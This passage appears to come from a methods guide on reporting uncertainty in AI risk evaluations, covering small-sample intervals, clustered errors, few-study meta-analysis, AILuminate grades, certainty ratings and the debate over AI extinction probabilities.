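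The weighted benefit of 62 for sabotage assumes a 5-point spread between domains. If the spread were 10 points, the current variance would be 39 and the weighted benefit would be about 209. A pooling assumption that makes an estimate look too precise therefore also makes further testing look less useful.

The effect on a decision can be even larger. Suppose the company adds safeguards only if the updated estimate exceeds 20%. With a spread of 5, one more study has about a 0.2% chance of raising the estimate that high, so the study hardly seems worth running. With a spread of 10, the chance is about 20%. An aggregator with a specific reason to think a domain is unusual should use the wider spread to plan the next study.

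The choice of test matters as well as the choice of domain. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is sensitive to small differences between models near that level but useless for other models. Varying the difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level.

Under Epoch's equation and its assumption about noise, a benchmark on which a model should score 50% provides about as much information as five similar benchmarks on which it should score 95%, or 25 on which it should score 99%. For a model near the frontier, one new test of the right difficulty can therefore be more informative than a large collection of old ones.

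## Reporting sparse or conflicting evidence

An estimate is hard to use unless readers can see how wrong it might be. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It works well with thousands of independent trials, but AI risk evaluations often have a few dozen trials, groups of related questions, or only two or three studies. The right interval depends on which of these problems the data have.

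| Data | Interval to report | Common shortcut and how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a few hundred trials | Wilson or Bayesian | The usual interval is too narrow and may include impossible rates |
| Groups of related questions | Usual interval with clustered standard errors | Treating questions as independent can make the interval a third of the right width |
| Related questions from only a few groups | Usual interval, widened using a correlation estimated elsewhere | Clustered standard errors are still too small |
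| Two models, same questions | Interval for the paired differences | Comparing two separate intervals can hide a real difference |
| Three to ten studies | Hartung–Knapp, checked against the conventional interval | The conventional interval treats a rough estimate of the spread as exact |
| Two studies | Interval with an assumed spread, stated openly | Hartung–Knapp may cover almost every possible value, or almost none |

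### Few trials

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of 20 trials. The usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. With no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which is why such a result needs the upper limit described earlier.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising, and it uses the sampling error that each of those rates would produce. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

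*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

For 1 failure in 20, this gives an interval of 0.9% to 23.6%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally plausible is almost the same, at 1.2% to 23.8%. For a risk estimate, the important change is the rise in the upper limit from about 15% to about 24%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each and known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the average varies, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended 95%. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the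 method assumes. With other distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally no lower than the usual interval's.

### Related questions

Benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For every pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies their deviations from the average score. It adds these products, divided by the squared number of questions, to the ordinary variance. If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

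Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied both formulas to the company's models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (the same questions in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's questions provided only about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would. RACE-H has the same format but a very different ratio, so an aggregator can't guess the correction from a description of the benchmark. Miller therefore asks evaluators to report the number of groups of related questions as well as the number of questions.

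When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired difference has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.2 if the scores are treated as unrelated. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered and paired intervals.

Clustered standard errors need many groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark that generates variants of each problem from a template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The usual interval had almost the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of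 clustering, raised coverage only to 85%. In a similar test with 40 software tasks from a single code repository, the clustered bootstrap had 0% coverage, because the variation between repositories can't be estimated from only one.

Qiu proposes estimating the correlation within groups from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. With a correlation of 0.74 and ten variants per template, the interval becomes 2.77 times as wide, and coverage returns to roughly 95%. However, the correction worked badly for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage reaching only 76% with ten templates. This is a serious limitation for misuse estimates, because an attacker can also try many times.

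### Few studies

The conventional method for combining studies, DerSimonian–Laird, estimates the between-source spread and then treats it as exact. According to *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, it tends to underestimate the spread when there are fewer than about ten studies, which makes the interval deceptively narrow. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the Hartung–Knapp method performs considerably better. For *k* studies of equal size, it is:

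*average ± t × (standard deviation of the results ÷ √k)*

The multiplier *t* is the one given earlier for an unknown spread.

The Hartung–Knapp method gives too narrow an interval when a few studies agree by luck. For example, if three studies of 50 trials each find failure rates of 10%, 10% and 12%, the method gives an interval of 7.8% to 13.5%, but sampling error alone gives 5.7% to 15.6%. *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, a European food-safety opinion, used Hartung–Knapp but included extra analyses because of this problem.

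*Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a modified version that keeps the conventional standard error whenever it is larger than the Hartung–Knapp one. For the same three studies, the modified version gives a range of 0% to 21.5%. *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) recommends showing conventional results alongside Hartung–Knapp results so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

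With two studies, no formula gives a useful interval from the results alone. Suppose the two good studies in the running example found 4 and 7 failures in 50 trials each, or 8% and 14%. The Hartung–Knapp method gives an interval of 0% to 49%. If the aggregator assumes a spread between studies of 4 points, based on similar tests, the interval is 3% to 19%. With a spread of 8 points, it is 0% to 24%. The aggregator should report an interval with an assumed spread, say where the assumption came from, and show a wider alternative.

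### The average and the next setting

An interval for the average does not show what to expect in any particular setting. Suppose eight studies measure the difference in persuasiveness between a model and a person, in standard deviations. The mean effect is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.04 and a between-source spread of 0.12. The Hartung–Knapp multiplier for eight studies is 2.36, so the interval for the average runs from −0.04 to 0.14.

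Someone who plans to use the model in a new setting needs a prediction interval, which also includes the spread:

*average ± t × √(standard error² + spread²)*

By convention, *t* is slightly larger here (2.45) because the calculation also uses an estimated spread. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.36. On average the model is barely more persuasive than a person, but its advantage would exceed 0.2 in roughly one setting in eight.

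Even with many more studies, the prediction interval would stay much wider than the interval for the average. With 100 studies and the same spread, the interval for the average would run from about 0.03 to 0.07, and the prediction interval from −0.19 to 0.29. A government that wants the overall effect across many settings can use the interval for the average, but a company about to deploy one kind of chatbot should use the prediction interval. Even the prediction interval is too narrow if the studies share a bias or the new setting is unlike all of them.

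### Why heterogeneity statistics mislead

An *I*² of zero (no variation beyond chance) looks like proof that the studies agree, but with few studies it is weak evidence.

In the running example, real differences between teams contribute 16 to a good study's variance and chance contributes 18, so the true *I*² is 47%. With three such studies, the calculated *I*² would be zero about 41% of the time and above 75% about 12% of the time. The usual significance test for differences between studies would detect the real differences only about 20% of the time. With twenty studies, the calculated *I*² would be zero about 5% of the time.

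*I*² also depends on the size of the studies. If each team ran 500 trials instead of 50, the true *I*² would rise from 47% to 90%, even though the teams would differ by as much as before. The spread in percentage points, together with the range of values the aggregator considered, is more useful to readers.

### Showing an untested domain

Suppose an overall safety score averages five domains, each marked out of 100. Four domains average 80 and nobody has tested the fifth. If the fifth scored 0, the overall score would be 64, and if it scored 100, the overall score would be 84:

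*lowest = (4 × 80 + 0) ÷ 5 = 64*

*highest = (4 × 80 + 100) ÷ 5 = 84*

Averaging the four tested domains gives an overall score of 80, which is correct only if the untested fifth domain would also score 80. Readers can't see that assumption. Requiring a minimum number of benchmarks does not help if they all cover the same four domains.

The range can change a comparison. If a rival model averaged 77 across all five domains, the partly tested model would be better only if it scored more than 65 in the fifth. The ranking is therefore unknown, although averaging only the four tested domains would put the partly tested model ahead.

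An aggregator with some evidence about the fifth domain can narrow the range. If expert judgement or partial pooling suggests a score between 40 and 90, the overall score lies between 72 and 82. The report should still give the range of 64 to 84, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the untested domain. Some aggregators use the lowest domain score instead of the average, because they believe strength in one area can't make up for danger in another. The overall score could then be as low as zero if one domain is untested.

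### AILuminate's overall and hazard grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. An ensemble of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. Every grade except the highest depends on how a system's rate of violations compares with a reference system's.

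| Grade | Rate of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | More than half but less than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons gives each system one overall grade, based on all its answers, and a separate grade for each hazard. The overall grade is for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy or release a system, but it can hide a severe weakness. Suppose the reference rate is 2% for every hazard, and each hazard has the same number of prompts. If a system violates the rules in 1% of its answers on each of eleven hazards and 12% on weapons, its overall rate is 1.9%, which earns a Good even though its weapons grade is Poor.

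The hazard grades can mislead too, because each hazard has its own reference rate. A system with 2% violations would get a Poor where the reference rate is 0.5% and a Very Good where it is 4%. The reference is the worse score of the two best small, relatively open models, so an unchanged system's grade can also fall as those models improve.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the automatic judges the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judges to miss few unsafe answers, which leads to many false alarms. They argue that measuring the reference with the same judges substantially reduces the effect on grades. False alarms still pull the ratio of the system's violation rate to the reference's towards 1. Suppose a system really violates the rules in 1% of answers and the reference in 2%, which would earn the system a Very Good. If the judges also flag 2% of safe answers, the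 measured rates are about 3% and 4%, and the system gets only a Good. With the same share of false alarms, a system with three times the reference's true rate would move from Poor to Fair.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around an AILuminate result can span several grades. A report that uses the benchmark should therefore give the overall grade, the worst hazard grade and the range of grades within the error band. It should also list what the grade does not cover, including bias, long conversations and expert attackers.

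### Stating certainty separately

An interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. Readers also need to know how much to trust the calculation itself, and medicine and climate science both have standard language for expressing this.

Medical guideline groups use GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or likely publication bias. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

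Under these rules, the biology trial described earlier would start at high certainty. Its wide confidence interval would lower the rating by at least one level. The trial tested models from 2025, so its evidence about current models is indirect, which would lower the rating by at least one more level. Certainty about how much a current model helps novices would therefore be low at best. Lowering the rating for imprecision doesn't penalise a small study twice, as long as nobody uses the rating as a weight.

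Benchmarks and red-team tests are neither randomised trials nor observational studies in GRADE's sense, so an aggregator has to choose a starting certainty level for them. The aggregator could reasonably start every test that measures the right event at "high" and subtract levels for problems found in grading.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates the likelihood of an outcome from confidence in the finding. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the quality and consistency of the evidence. A report could therefore state, with low confidence, that a model's failure rate is likely to exceed 5%.

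Reports on AI evaluations should apply the IPCC's emphasis on agreement carefully, because tests that share a bias can produce very similar results. Only agreement between teams that use different methods should raise confidence.

### A complete report entry

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants raised concerns about the lack of standard templates for reporting evaluations. A template for aggregate estimates could show the estimate from high-quality evidence alone beside the estimate from all available results, along with the facts readers need to choose between them.

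In the running example, the two good studies average 11%. Suppose that the eighteen weak studies average 6% and that all twenty teams tested the same version of the model.

| | Restricted set | Full set, equal weights | Full set, weighted by expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 11% | 6.5% | 9% |
| 95% interval for the average | 3% to 19% | 0% to 16% | 3% to 16% |
| 95% range for a new team's careful test | 0% to 22% | 0% to 19% | 0% to 19% |
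| Sources | 2 independent | 20, of which 18 used the same default settings | Same as full set |
| Trials | 100 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Model release and test dates | Released May 2026, tested in June | Released May 2026, tested June to September | Same as full set |
| Likely direction of bias | None known | Too low | Too low, but by less |
| Certainty | Low | Very low | Low |

The number of sources should be reported with the note about default settings, because the eighteen weak studies together are only about as informative as one good study. Without the note, the full set would look ten times as well supported as the restricted set.

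The intervals are based on an assumed 4-point spread between good studies and an assumed shared bias of about 5 points, in either direction, in the weak ones. Neither number comes from the twenty studies, so the entry should state both and explain where they came from. If the aggregator believes the weak results are too low and can say by how much, it should correct them and show the corrected estimate in another column.

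A summary for people who read only one sentence could be: "The model gives dangerous advice in about 9% of cases (95% interval 3% to 16%), but certainty is low because only two teams have tested it carefully."

For an untested domain, the aggregator should write "not tested" instead of giving an estimate, and list the date and scope of the search that found nothing. If the aggregator borrows an estimate from related domains, it should put that estimate on a separate line and label it as borrowed.

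### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics think a numerical estimate can do harm even when it is carefully labeled. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

They consider three ways to justify such a probability. The first is the frequency of similar past events, which car insurers use, but no past event is similar enough. The second is a reliable theory, which astronomers have for asteroid impacts, but AI risk depends on technology and politics as well as physics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record.

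A track record can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports anything below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. Discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of argument in the tournament, with incentives to persuade, moved neither side much.

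When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that estimates had not become more rigorous. They do think forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects can be useful. Their argument has little force against the 9% in the report entry, because that figure comes from counted failures in tests. It applies fully if someone multiplies the 9% by a series of guesses to get the probability of a catastrophe.

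Forecasters reply that governments will act on some view of the risk anyway. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. According to a forum summary of the post, they also let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Tracking accuracy works for near-term events, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, where no track record can distinguish 1% from one in a million. People who decline to calculate still have to make a judgement, and *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that a verbal summary of very different studies can be as difficult as a statistical one, and more subjective.

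Risk modellers want to break the problem into parts, such as how many people attempt an attack and how often each stage succeeds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue that this lets governments compare risks, set measurable thresholds and update estimates as evidence arrives. They also think building the model is useful before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. But they concede that nobody has a principled way to combine benchmarks, incident records and expert judgement. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, although a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be dependent.

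*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting coarse bands, such as one for each factor of ten, instead of precise probabilities. Bands prevent a guess from looking like a measurement, but they don't resolve a large disagreement. In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, which would fall across three such bands.

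In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is more concerned about verdicts that outsiders can't check. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did good work. By this standard, a detailed report is better than an unsupported probability, even if the report doesn't estimate one.

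Full disclosure isn't always possible. Cotra notes that METR published its methods for the Hugging Face report but not its prompts or code, and a biology team may have to withhold much more. A report entry can at least state what evidence is missing and why.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence can be dangerous because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, concrete evidence of an existential risk may appear too late. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, the claim that restrictions would increase it also needs strong evidence.

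Better evidence may also arrive too late to describe the model in question, as the biology trial's results did.

A decision-maker can act while waiting for a study. Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs $1 million a month, and going without it costs $10 million a month if the danger is real. If there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, going without the safeguard for six months has an expected cost of $18 million, while using it costs $6 million.

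The safeguard is worth adding if that chance exceeds 10%. People who estimate it at 20% and 60% can agree to add the safeguard now without settling on a number. If their estimates are 1% and 30%, they can't, and a study that could move either estimate across the 10% threshold would be much more useful than one that only narrows the interval.
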